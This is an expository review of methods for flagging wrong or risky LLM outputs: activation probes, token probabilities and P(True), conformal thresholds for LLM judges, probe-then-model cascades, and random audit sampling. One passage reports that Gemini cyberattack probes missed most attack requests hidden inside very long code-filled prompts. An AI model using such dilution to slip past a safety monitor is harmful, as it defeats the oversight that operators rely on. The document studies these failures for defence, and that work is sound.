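The stronger evidence for ranking answers by a probe comes when Wang separates confident answers from unsure ones. The baseline columns show the best single easily computed signal for each model and benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Confident: best baseline | Confident: probe | Unsure: best baseline | Unsure: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.766 | 0.669 | 0.722 |
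| FinQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.730 |
| FinQA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.755 | 0.651 | 0.715 |
| TAT-QA | Qwen3-8B | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.697 |
| TAT-QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.708 | 0.679 | 0.658 |
| TAT-QA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.593 | 0.684 | 0.613 | 0.543 |

On the confident FinQA answers, the probe leads by 0.13 to 0.15, and Wang puts the uncertainty at 0.02 to 0.04 either way. The lead is still 0.11 to 0.13 if an answer counts as confident when six of the eight repeats match, instead of all eight.

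Some of this is expected from how the groups are formed. P(True) and token probabilities tend to be high when a model repeats an answer, so they vary less within a group that contains only repeated answers. This is still the relevant comparison for an operator worried about errors that pass every other check.

The probe's lead among confident TAT-QA answers, 0.06 to 0.12 in AUROC, is much less secure. Each model gave only 44 to 74 confident-wrong answers there. With so few, the probe's own AUROC has a 95% margin of error of about 0.07 to 0.09 either way by the usual formula, which is roughly the size of the lead. The probe leads for all three models, but they answered the same questions, so the three results aren't independent. Among unsure TAT-QA answers, the probe scores below the baseline for two models, and for Gemma-2-9B it is close to chance.

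Some of the confident-wrong answers on FinQA are refusals, such as a statement that the filing doesn't give the figure, and a probe could score well just by recognising these. Wang found that refusals made up only 4–11% of the confident-wrong answers. Without them, the probe's lead grew slightly for Qwen3-8B (from 0.151 to 0.161) and Llama-3.1-8B (to 0.156), and fell for Gemma-2-9B (from 0.131 to 0.120). So the probe's advantage comes mostly from cases where the model gives a wrong number.

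The probe does more than reproduce self-consistency with less compute, since the rank correlation between the two is only 0.28 to 0.48. After Wang removed what all the confidence measures together could explain, the FinQA probe scores still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38, a modest link that accounts for 5% to 14% of the remaining variation. On confident answers, the general probe did about as well as one trained only on those answers in five of the six tests, so an operator wouldn't need a separate probe for them.

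Tan and colleagues provide an independent check on this result. For four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they trained probes, here small neural networks that take the last token's activations as input. They trained one set to distinguish correct answers from repeated errors, and another to distinguish correct answers from errors that varied between samples. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors. The best output-level signal for each model and dataset scored 0.55 to 0.75, which was 0.07 to 0.21 lower than the probe. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.36 to 0.54.

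But the same kind of probe scored 0.86 to 0.96 on the errors that varied, so repeated errors were harder to detect. Wang found that probes on FinQA ranked confident answers about as well as unsure ones. The two findings may be compatible. Tan and colleagues seem to have compared both kinds of error with correct answers in general. Models probably repeat most of their correct answers, so signs of uncertainty in the activations would help to separate these from errors that vary. Wang compared unsure errors only with unsure correct answers, which removes most of that difference in uncertainty.

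### Errors caught at a fixed review budget

Wang ranked all the answers by each signal and calculated what share of the wrong ones a team would find by reviewing the first 10%, 20% or 30%, because AUROC doesn't measure how many errors a team will find in a limited time. The last column combines the two rankings.

| Model and benchmark | Review budget | P(True) | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
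| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 10% | 22% | 27% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 20% | 37% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 30% | 50% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FinQA | 10% | 21% | 22% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FinQA | 20% | 36% | 38% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FinQA | 30% | 48% | 51% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FinQA | 10% | 18% | 26% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FinQA | 20% | 32% | 44% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FinQA | 30% | 44% | 58% | 58% |
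| Qwen3-8B, TAT-QA | 10% | 30% | 36% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B, TAT-QA | 20% | 51% | 51% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B, TAT-QA | 30% | 64% | 60% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B gives 6,105 answers on FinQA, of which about 1,840 are wrong. If a team reviews 20% of the answers, or 1,221, a random selection would include about 370 errors, a selection by P(True) about 680, and a selection by the probe about 830. About two in three of the answers the probe flags are wrong, but just over 1,000 errors would still go unreviewed.

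The review budget covers fewer answers than there are errors, so even a perfect ranking would catch only 66% of Qwen3-8B's errors, 63% of Gemma-2-9B's and 50% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The probe caught 45%, 44% and 38% respectively, which are respectable results given those limits.

At a review budget of 20%, the probe's gain over P(True) is 8 points for Qwen3-8B, 12 for Gemma-2-9B and only 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. This broadly fits the earlier division of errors, since the probe helps most for the two models that repeat many of their mistakes, but three models are too few to establish a rule. For Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistency is a more serious alternative to the probe than P(True) is. It had the higher AUROC but wasn't included in the triage comparison. On TAT-QA, the probe's advantage over P(True) disappears by a budget of 20%, and at 30% P(True) catches more errors.

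Wang used a probe to rank only the confident FinQA answers from Qwen3-8B, 23% of which are wrong. When reviewers read the most suspect 5% of this group, 79% of those answers are wrong, and reviewers catch 17% of the group's errors. At 10% the figures are 69% and 31%, and at 30% they are 45% and 60%. The probe outperformed P(True) at every review budget.

An operator can't apply this last exercise directly, because identifying the confident answers takes the eight extra samples. Wang proposes an arrangement that takes less computation, in which output-level signals send the visibly uncertain answers to review and the probe screens the rest. The combined ranking in the table roughly approximates that design. On FinQA it does about as well as the probe alone, never more than 2 points better and once 3 points worse.

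No human reviewers took part in these tests. Wang counts an error as caught if the answer is among those selected for review, so the percentages assume a reviewer who recognises every wrong number. A hurried analyst may approve a wrong answer that sounds confident and shows tidy working. If reviewers spotted four in five of the errors they were shown, the share caught using the probe would fall from 45% to 36%.

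### What the probe detects

Part of the probe's advantage doesn't come from what the language model has learned. Wang's probe had an AUROC of 0.625 even on a copy of the model with random weights. The score dropped to about 0.5 when Wang shuffled the labels, so the testing procedure doesn't explain the above-chance result. Probes on the token vectors that enter the first layer scored between 0.62 and 0.70.

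The comparison with output-level signals favors the probe, which learns from thousands of graded answers, whereas P(True) and token probabilities involve no training on the task. Even a probe on a random network did better on FinQA than Qwen3-8B's token log-probabilities, which reached only 0.605. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the text of the question and answer with the same labels. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between 0.625 and 0.786 is therefore a better estimate of what the trained model's activations contribute than the gap between chance and 0.786.

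Question difficulty could account for some of that distance. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that activations from early in the reasoning added little to a ranking across questions once the baseline included difficulty, though they still helped separate two answers to the same question. That result is discouraging because a review queue ranks answers across questions. Wang's probe uses more information, since it averages over the finished answer. In Wang's study, probes on the last token of the prompt, which can reflect only the question, did worse than probes on the answer, so the answer's activations seem to carry information beyond difficulty.

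They may not have to be the answering model's own activations. Tan and colleagues noticed that models rarely share their repeated errors: where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They passed each question and answer through a second model, trained another probe on that model's activations and took a weighted average of the two scores:

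score = (1 − λ) · s_own + λ · s_second

The weight λ is the value that performed best on validation data. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the combination raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

On science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the model's own activations scored 0.825 on repeated errors. A probe on the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which had only read the answer, scored 0.813, and one on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight on the answering model's own score was zero. Much of the signal here could therefore be obtained from any capable model that processed the same text, not just from the one that wrote the answer.

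Companies that buy answers through another firm's interface could still use a probe, although Wang concludes that they can't and must rely on P(True) and token probabilities. They could run an open model over the purchased answers and probe that model instead. *InterpDetect* did something close to this for financial questions, with classifiers that use internal signals from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. The classifiers also worked on responses from GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model. This approach requires an extra pass through the second model for every answer.

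Changing the dataset lowers the probe's performance more. When Wang trained the probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of P(True) or token probabilities, which need no training. This is a large loss given how similar the benchmarks are, since both consist of numerical questions about company filings. Wang replies that training a new probe takes little time or compute. That is true of the fitting, but it requires graded answers from the new task, and these were easy to get here only because every question had a known numerical answer.

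The study also tested only three models, all small by current standards, and Wang switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Each test was a single question with a numerical answer. Longer reasoning might make more of the mistakes visible in the output, or it might give the probe more information to use, and we can't tell which from these results.

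### Withholding doubtful answers in customer support

Huang and colleagues at the bank Capital One applied the idea to written answers. Their system helps customer-support agents at a financial company follow internal procedures. It searches about 8,500 documents and puts the best matches into a prompt, which a language model uses to write an answer. If the confidence score is too low, the agent doesn't see the answer.

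Human agents mark answers with a thumb up or down as they work. Huang and colleagues sampled answers with each rating, and subject-matter experts then produced the training labels by judging whether each answer was complete, correct and supported by the retrieved text. This is slower than using a grading program but more careful than using the agents' ratings directly.

The classifier is more elaborate than Wang's. Huang and colleagues take the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at one layer and feed them, token by token, into an LSTM, a small network that updates a running summary as it reads a sequence. They found that a simple feedforward network missed patterns in the order of the tokens. Training minimises

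L = L_CE + λ · H(mean confidence − share correct)

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, and λ sets the strength of the second term, which penalises any gap between average confidence and accuracy in a batch. H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small gap but only linearly with a large one, so a few badly labelled examples do less harm.

The full version reached an AUROC of 0.772, and removing the second term lowered it to 0.741. A score based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.663. A commercial classifier from Vectara that checks whether an answer follows from its source text reached 0.590, or 0.634 after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning used the same expert labels, this result helps to answer the doubt about Wang's baselines, because even a fine-tuned text classifier scored well below the method that uses activations.

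The next table shows what happens to the answers as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Answers withheld | Share of displayed answers that are correct | Share of correct answers displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 29.9% | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 52.0% | 0.97 | 0.52 |

Huang and colleagues highlight the threshold of 0.5, where accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 100 are wrong before filtering. The system withholds 299, of which roughly 60 are wrong and 240 correct. Withholding the same number at random would have stopped about 30 errors, so the score stops about twice as many, but four in five of the withheld answers were correct. A threshold of 0.1 looks like a better tradeoff. It stops around 45 errors while withholding 100 correct answers. Raising the threshold to 0.5 withholds another 140 or so correct answers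 and stops perhaps 10 to 15 more errors.

Activations from layer 16, halfway through the model, worked at least as well as those from the last layer, with 97% of displayed answers correct when the system withheld 31.3%. Stopping at the middle layer also saves time, which is useful because this system computes the score in a second run after the answer is complete. With vLLM, the software that the company uses in production, the average time for the score fell from 206 to 127 milliseconds, a saving of 38%. (The paper's figure of 42.5% matches a comparison between the slower time on one software framework and the faster time on another.)

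The company's data are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The test also uses the score more harshly than a review queue would, because it withholds flagged answers. Review delays a correct answer by a few minutes, whereas withholding it leaves the support agent to find the procedure without it, possibly with a customer on the line.

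## The case for confidence scores that need no access to activations

Capital One could use activations because it ran Llama itself. A company that buys answers through another firm's interface gets the text and sometimes the token probabilities. Output-level signals need nothing more, which spares the company from hosting and probing an open model. They also carry over to a new model at once, since the same prompt or vote works on the day the model changes, whereas a probe needs retraining. (The team still has to reset its threshold, because a confidence of 0.9 from one model may mean something different from another.)

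Besides ranking answers, these signals can be used to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people, as Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) did in *Trust or Escalate*. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes on paired responses, their method guaranteed over 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the pairs.

### Four signals and their costs

Token probabilities take no extra work to obtain where the interface returns them, but they reflect wording as well as confidence. A model that always names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut may still divide its probability between "Hartford" and "The capital is Hartford". This problem does not arise when the answer is a single label, as when an LLM judge writes "A" or "B" for the better of two responses.

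P(True) avoids the problem of wording because a model only has to rate how likely a finished answer is to be true. The same model that wrote the answer can rate it, or a different one can. Verbalised confidence (the model's stated rating) and self-consistency (the agreement between repeated answers) need only text, so they work through any interface. The table compares how much each method adds to the cost of a 300-token answer.

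| Signal | Needs token probabilities | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | yes | none |
| P(True) | yes | one call that rereads the question and answer and writes one token |
| Verbalised confidence | no | a few more tokens |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | no | eight more answers, about 2,400 tokens |

On financial questions, self-consistency beat Wang's probe in three of six tests, while the two signals Wang tried that need less compute never did. Of the signals available through every interface, verbalised confidence needs the least compute, but it has a poor record with older models. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested four open judges on three preference benchmarks. Stated confidence ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.50, no better than guessing, while the token probability of the verdict reached 0.66 to 0.80. GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence scored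 only 0.55 in tests by Jung and colleagues.

Newer models may be better at stating how confident they are. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write a probability for each possible verdict. These probabilities ranked its errors with an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, while the older judges had scored about 0.5 on RewardBench. The prompts and samples differed, so the model may not account for the whole improvement. Still, a probe might add less to the stated confidence of a model like GPT-6 than to that of the smaller open judges Radharapu and colleagues tested.

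Stated confidence still fails on some material. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether each of 200 general responses contained hallucinations, without giving it a reference text to check against. It agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, but gave its verdicts an average probability of 0.96.

### How a threshold earns a guarantee

Jung and colleagues start from a judge that compares two responses. To measure confidence, they prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples of human preferences from a different annotator. They call these prompts simulated annotators. The confidence is the highest average probability that any verdict y receives:

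c(x) = max over y of (1/N) · Σ p(y | x, examples from annotator j)  (sum over the N annotators)

If the five prompts give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A and the confidence is 0.75.

With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723, compared with the plain probability of the verdict. The method's name is a little overstated, because most of the gain on AlpacaEval came from having examples and averaging over several prompts. When Jung and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with coin flips, calibration error was still only 0.113 and AUROC 0.705. But on TL;DR, a set of summaries, the real labels accounted for nearly all of a smaller gain in AUROC, from 0.731 to 0.755.

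The guarantee concerns the verdicts whose confidence reaches a threshold λ:

P(verdict matches the human majority | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here α is the rate of disagreement the team will tolerate, and δ is the risk that an unlucky calibration set produces a threshold that is too lax. Jung and colleagues calibrated on 500 human-labeled pairs and set δ to 0.1.

Suppose a team tolerates 15% disagreement. It begins with a strict threshold that 200 of the 500 calibration pairs pass, and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could be higher. The team therefore calculates the highest true rate at which 20 or fewer disagreements would occur in at least 10% of samples. That rate is 13.3%, so the threshold is acceptable. The team then tries a looser threshold, which 300 pairs pass, with 39 disagreements. The observed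 rate is 13% and the upper bound is 15.8%, which exceeds the limit, so the team stops and keeps the stricter threshold.

Pairs below the threshold go to a stronger, more expensive judge with its own threshold, an arrangement called a cascade. Jung and colleagues ran Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. A pair that falls below every judge's threshold gets no verdict, and in a review system it would go to a person. The table shows averages over 1,000 random splits of the data.

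| Dataset | Target agreement | Pairs accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, one prompt per judge | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, without GPT-4 | 80% | 68.3% | 90.8% |

The safety margin accounts for much of this reliability. Jung and colleagues also ran GPT-4 alone with no allowance for chance, using the loosest threshold that met the 85% target on the calibration data. That threshold accepted 60.9% of pairs but met the target in only 54.4% of runs.

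Using five prompts per judge is hard to justify on cost. On Chatbot Arena, the full cascade cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per pair. With one prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as a GPT-4 call, and the share of pairs accepted fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

The guarantee limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, not the share of all errors that pass. Of 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs at the 85% target, the cascade accepts 632, and people disagree with about 90 of those verdicts, which nobody reviews. People often disagree with each other about the rejected pairs. When several people labelled the same pairs, the majority view had 90% support on accepted pairs and 82% on rejected ones. Reviewers of the rejected pairs will therefore be settling matters of taste as well as correcting mistakes.

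The mathematics also requires the calibration pairs to be a random sample of the material the judge will evaluate in use. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on responses from one group of language models and testing on responses from another. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though it accepted slightly fewer pairs.

### Two later versions

The rule in SCOPE is more permissive. It accepts a threshold if the calibration pairs that pass it satisfy

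Σ (E_i − α) ≤ −1

where E_i is 1 if the verdict on pair i is wrong and 0 if it is right. With a tolerance of 10% and 100 accepted pairs, the rule allows nine errors. The bound that Jung and colleagues use would allow five. The price is a weaker promise. Badshah and colleagues guarantee that the error rate stays within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, assuming that calibration and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They don't guarantee it for the one calibration set that a team actually has.

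With a 10% limit, the error rate among accepted verdicts averaged 9.7% to 9.9% over 1,000 splits. An average this close to the limit suggests that a large share of individual splits, perhaps almost half, exceeded it. A team that calibrates once and relies on the result for months has reason to prefer the stricter bound.

The share of verdicts accepted depends heavily on the judge and the material. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, it ranged from 25% for the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, to 54% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. On RewardBench it ranged from 59% to 98%. Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% on MT-Bench cut the share to 2% for the Qwen judge and 7% for the Llama judge.

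Badshah and colleagues also replace the five simulated annotators with two calls to the judge. They show it each pair of responses in both orders and base the score on its average probability for the same response. A judge that favours whichever response comes first might give response A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. The average is 0.5, which correctly indicates that the verdict is worthless. For two Qwen judges on three benchmarks, this score had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81, compared with 0.59 to 0.69 for simulated annotators. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this version of simulated annotators counted votes, which discards information, whereas Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities.

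Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, question whether the original guarantee holds in practice. Jung and colleagues assume that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. Jin and colleagues found cases where it doesn't, and reran the method with newer judges on four datasets and two cascades. The method should reach the target of 85% agreement in at least 90% of runs, but it did so for only two of the eight combinations of dataset and cascade. On HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, the two cascades reached the target in 47% and 37% of runs.

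A badly ordered score probably doesn't fully explain the failures. If a team fixes its list of thresholds in advance and tests them from the strictest down, it can end on a bad threshold only by first accepting the strictest bad one. The bound limits the chance of that to 10%, no matter how erratic the scores are below that threshold. Poor ordering should therefore reduce the share of cases accepted without breaking the guarantee. Noise in the test sets, or setting several judges' thresholds from the same 500 pairs, may also have contributed.

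The remedy that Jin and colleagues propose is a trained score. They run the judge with many different subsets of the human examples, collect the resulting probabilities and feed them to a small neural network. Training penalises the network whenever a verdict that people agreed with fails to score higher than one they rejected by at least a margin γ:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(C_agree − C_disagree − γ) / 0.1))

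A wider margin, γ, forces the two groups further apart but is harder to satisfy when the labels are noisy, so the training procedure adjusts it during training. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.79, up from between 0.61 and 0.74 for simulated annotators. The success rate of the guarantee rose in all eight combinations, but it stayed below 90% in six of them, and on HH-RLHF it was only 52% and 43%.

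The trained score also needs much more labelled data and computation than simpler output-level signals. It requires about 3,000 labelled examples for each dataset. Five annotators with five examples each yield 155 subsets, and by the paper's formula the judge has to run once per subset on every new pair.

### Putting a probe score through the same procedure

Neither guarantee depends on where the score comes from, so a team could train a probe, fix its weights, score a calibration set and choose the threshold by either rule. The calibration answers must not have been used in training, and they must come from the material the filter will handle.

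A probe would suit the design of Jin and colleagues particularly well. Their network is already a small supervised classifier, and giving it activations instead of 155 sets of output probabilities would reduce the work to one pass. All three papers tested only scores derived from the judge's output, so we don't know how many cases a probe would accept.

Both rules use only the order of the scores, so they would work poorly with Radharapu and colleagues' probes, which were well calibrated but ranked answers weakly. Wang's probe ranked better, but if people reviewed the most suspect 30% of Qwen3-8B's financial answers, about 18% of the rest would still be wrong. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy would require far more review. The procedure can certify a good score, but with a poor one it sends nearly all answers to people. Mukherjee and Sitaram's similar 90% rule accepted no answers on the hard subjective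 benchmarks.

### A probe first, then a larger model

A team with access to activations can also combine the two approaches by running a probe on every answer and using a larger model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. The main tests of this design had it detect kinds of request, not wrong answers. The text usually makes clear whether a request concerns a medical emergency, but recognising a wrong answer can take knowledge that neither model has. The results are evidence that the combination works, but they don't show how many wrong answers it would catch.

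McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a bad reply could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets. The design they chose, an attention probe, learns which tokens to weigh most heavily:

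score = sigmoid(Σ_t w_t (v · h_t)), where w_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

Here h_t is the activation vector at token t, q determines how much each token counts, and v measures how strongly that token suggests high stakes.

The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best LLM monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm affects the user. When the probe is a first filter, a false alarm only triggers a call to another model, so the probe can run at a false-positive rate of 20–40%, where it detects far more high-stakes conversations. The probe uses about a millionth of the computation of an LLM monitor.

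The routing rule ranks all conversations by probe score and sends those nearest the median to the larger model. With a 20% allowance, it sends those between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Their final score is the average of the probe's score and the larger model's, while the rest keep the probe's score. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the same AUROC as using that Llama alone on all of them. No combination beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B run on every conversation.

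Centring the rule on the median makes sense only because McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets, so that half the conversations were high-stakes. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, the boundary between wrong and correct answers lies nearer the 10th percentile, and the median answer is almost certainly correct. An error filter that copied the rule would therefore use its larger model on answers that are probably correct already.

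Labelled examples from the target dataset helped considerably. Adding 32 conversations, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe, and with more examples it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The GPT-4o examples remained useful even when 256 real ones were available. Hand-written tests showed how much the probe relied on vocabulary. It marked a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" changed the classification.

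*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google DeepMind that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The system treats a request as harmless if its probe score is at or below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is at or above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies requests with scores in between.

Passing about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). This error rate counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The error bars overlap widely, so it is safer to conclude that the combination did about as well as Flash, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If every request cost the same to process, passing on 8% would cut the cost only about twelvefold, so the larger saving probably reflects either a different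 choice of thresholds or Flash tending to receive the shorter requests.

The probes were trained on short prompts and had a serious weakness on long ones. Kramár and colleagues showed this by hiding attack requests in very long prompts filled with computer code.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
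| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring token | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

When scores are averaged over hundreds of thousands of tokens, a short attack barely changes the average. Using the highest token score avoids this, but in a long text some harmless token will usually score high. Kramár and colleagues chose to average over windows of ten tokens and use the highest average. Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but took 22 times the resources.

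The cascade doesn't protect against this, because a diluted attack gets a confidently low score and never reaches Flash. An error filter could fail in the same way. Wang's probe averages over the whole answer, which suits a short calculation, but one wrong figure in a long report might barely change the average.

### Escalating from a cheap judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) uses the same kind of cascade but needs no activations. JEV is a hosted service from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no text. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, the scheme accepts JEV's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the case without seeing that verdict. The table compares this scheme with the other cascades.

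| Scheme | First check | Cases passed on | Who decides those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | small judge | confidence below a threshold | stronger judge, or nobody |
| McKenzie and colleagues | probe | scores nearest the median | average of both scores |
| Kramár and colleagues | probe | scores between two thresholds | larger model |
| Li and colleagues | JEV | confidence below a threshold | stronger judge |

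Li and colleagues set the threshold relative to the stronger judge. They run both judges on about 100 labelled cases and record d for each one, which is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right and 0 otherwise. They then take the loosest threshold that satisfies

mean(d) − 1.645 · s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n the number of cases. This keeps the likely loss of accuracy within two percentage points of GPT-6, but it doesn't promise any particular level of accuracy or agreement with people. GPT-6's verdict is also final, even when its own confidence is low.

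The main test covered 1,610 pairs of responses and used a threshold of 0.9, chosen earlier with a simpler rule that ignored sampling error. The cascade kept JEV's verdict on 68.5% of pairs and sent the rest, which contained 85% of JEV's errors, to GPT-6. It was right on 93.4% of all pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, with thresholds set by the stricter rule, the cascade sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%.

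The simpler rule failed when Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge. The rule set the threshold at 0.7 based on 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. The cascade then gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. A calibration set that mixes easy and hard cases can produce a threshold that is wrong for the hard ones.

In one task that closely resembles error filtering, JEV read 3,000 short answers from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and judged whether the evidence provided for each question supported the answer. It caught 80.1% of the hallucinated answers and accepted 94.4% of the correct ones, compared with 79.6% and 97.1% for GPT-6. Some of the apparent errors were faults in the benchmark. When a person rechecked 26 answers that both models had supposedly misjudged, the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label on 24 of them.

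A second model can therefore find many wrong answers from the text alone if it has reference text to check them against. Without reference text, JEV agreed with human labels on 53.5% of general responses, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, so no confidence threshold could have helped. Its confidence was also less reliable when the worse of two responses was more elaborately written, with the AUROC falling from 0.84 to 0.76.

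Escalation can't correct a mistake that both models make. Across the preference and HaluEval tests, JEV gave 2,332 verdicts with a confidence of 1. About 50 were wrong according to the benchmarks' labels, though some of those labels are probably mistaken. GPT-6 and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332, so escalating them to GPT-6 would have changed almost nothing.

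## The case for reviewing everything, or a random sample

Whatever signal a filter uses, some errors will look safe, as about 50 of JEV's wrong verdicts did, so nobody will read them. But full review covers every answer, and a random sample gives each answer the same chance of being checked, however trustworthy it looks.

### How a filter hides its own errors

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and a probe about as good as Wang's flags 200 answers for review. The flagged answers contain 135 errors, and the 800 unflagged answers contain the other 165.

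If reviewers recognise every error they see, the team will record 135 corrections in 200 reviews, a precision of 67.5%, which looks respectable. The team can't work out recall, because its records would be the same if the 800 unreviewed answers contained five errors instead of 165. Users may complain about some of the missed errors, but a plausible wrong figure can go unnoticed for a long time.

Retraining can make this worse. The reviewers' verdicts are the easiest new labels to get, and the team may train on them while counting every unreviewed answer as correct. Then 165 of the 300 errors enter the training data labeled as correct, and the next probe learns to give high scores to answers like them. A test on the same labels would also show perfect recall for the old filter, because the only errors they include are the ones it flagged.

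Training on the 200 reviewed answers alone avoids the false labels, but the second probe then has to extrapolate from the most suspect fifth of the answers to the other four fifths. In theory this needn't distort anything, because among answers with identical activations, the share of errors doesn't depend on whether anyone reviewed them. However, a linear probe only approximates the relation between activations and errors. If a new document format causes many of the missed errors and the first probe's weights don't respond to it, the 200 reviewed answers will include few of those errors, and the second probe will probably miss them too.

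### Measuring what passes

The remedy is an audit sample, a random selection of unflagged answers that people check. Say they check 100 of the 800 and find that 21 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 21%, with a 95% interval of

0.21 ± 1.96 · √(0.21 · 0.79 / 100) = 0.21 ± 0.08

or about 13% to 29%. Across all 800 answers that means roughly 168 missed errors, and plausibly anything from 104 to 232. Adding the 135 errors that the reviewers caught puts the filter's recall at about 45%, with a range of 37% to 56%. A hundred checks are therefore enough to reject a claim that the filter catches 80% of errors, but far too few to show that a new version catches five points more.

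The formula is useless when an audit finds no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. The team can instead calculate an upper bound, as Jung and colleagues do for disagreement. If the true error rate is p, the probability that 300 random checks find no errors is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So 300 checks with no errors give an upper bound of about 1%, or eight errors in 800. When no errors are found, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of checks.

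A small audit can find no errors even when the error rate is several percent. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had pairs of language models transcribe entries from old French medical directories and accepted the fields on which both models agreed. People checked 60 of the accepted fields and found no errors. By the same approximation, the error rate could still be 5%, or about 550 of the 11,300 or so fields that one pair agreed on. Yi calculated that the rate should be below 0.4% if the models make their errors independently, but confirming that would take about 750 checks with no errors found.

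An audit also provides labels for unflagged answers, which retraining would otherwise lack. Each of the 100 audited answers represents eight unflagged ones, so the team can give it a weight of 8 in training and each flagged answer a weight of 1. The weighted set then resembles the full 1,000 answers. The audit raises the number of checks from 200 to 300.

### When a random sample is enough

A team that only wants to know how often its model is wrong doesn't need a filter. If people check 300 answers drawn at random from a large pool and 90 are wrong, the error rate is 30%, give or take five points.

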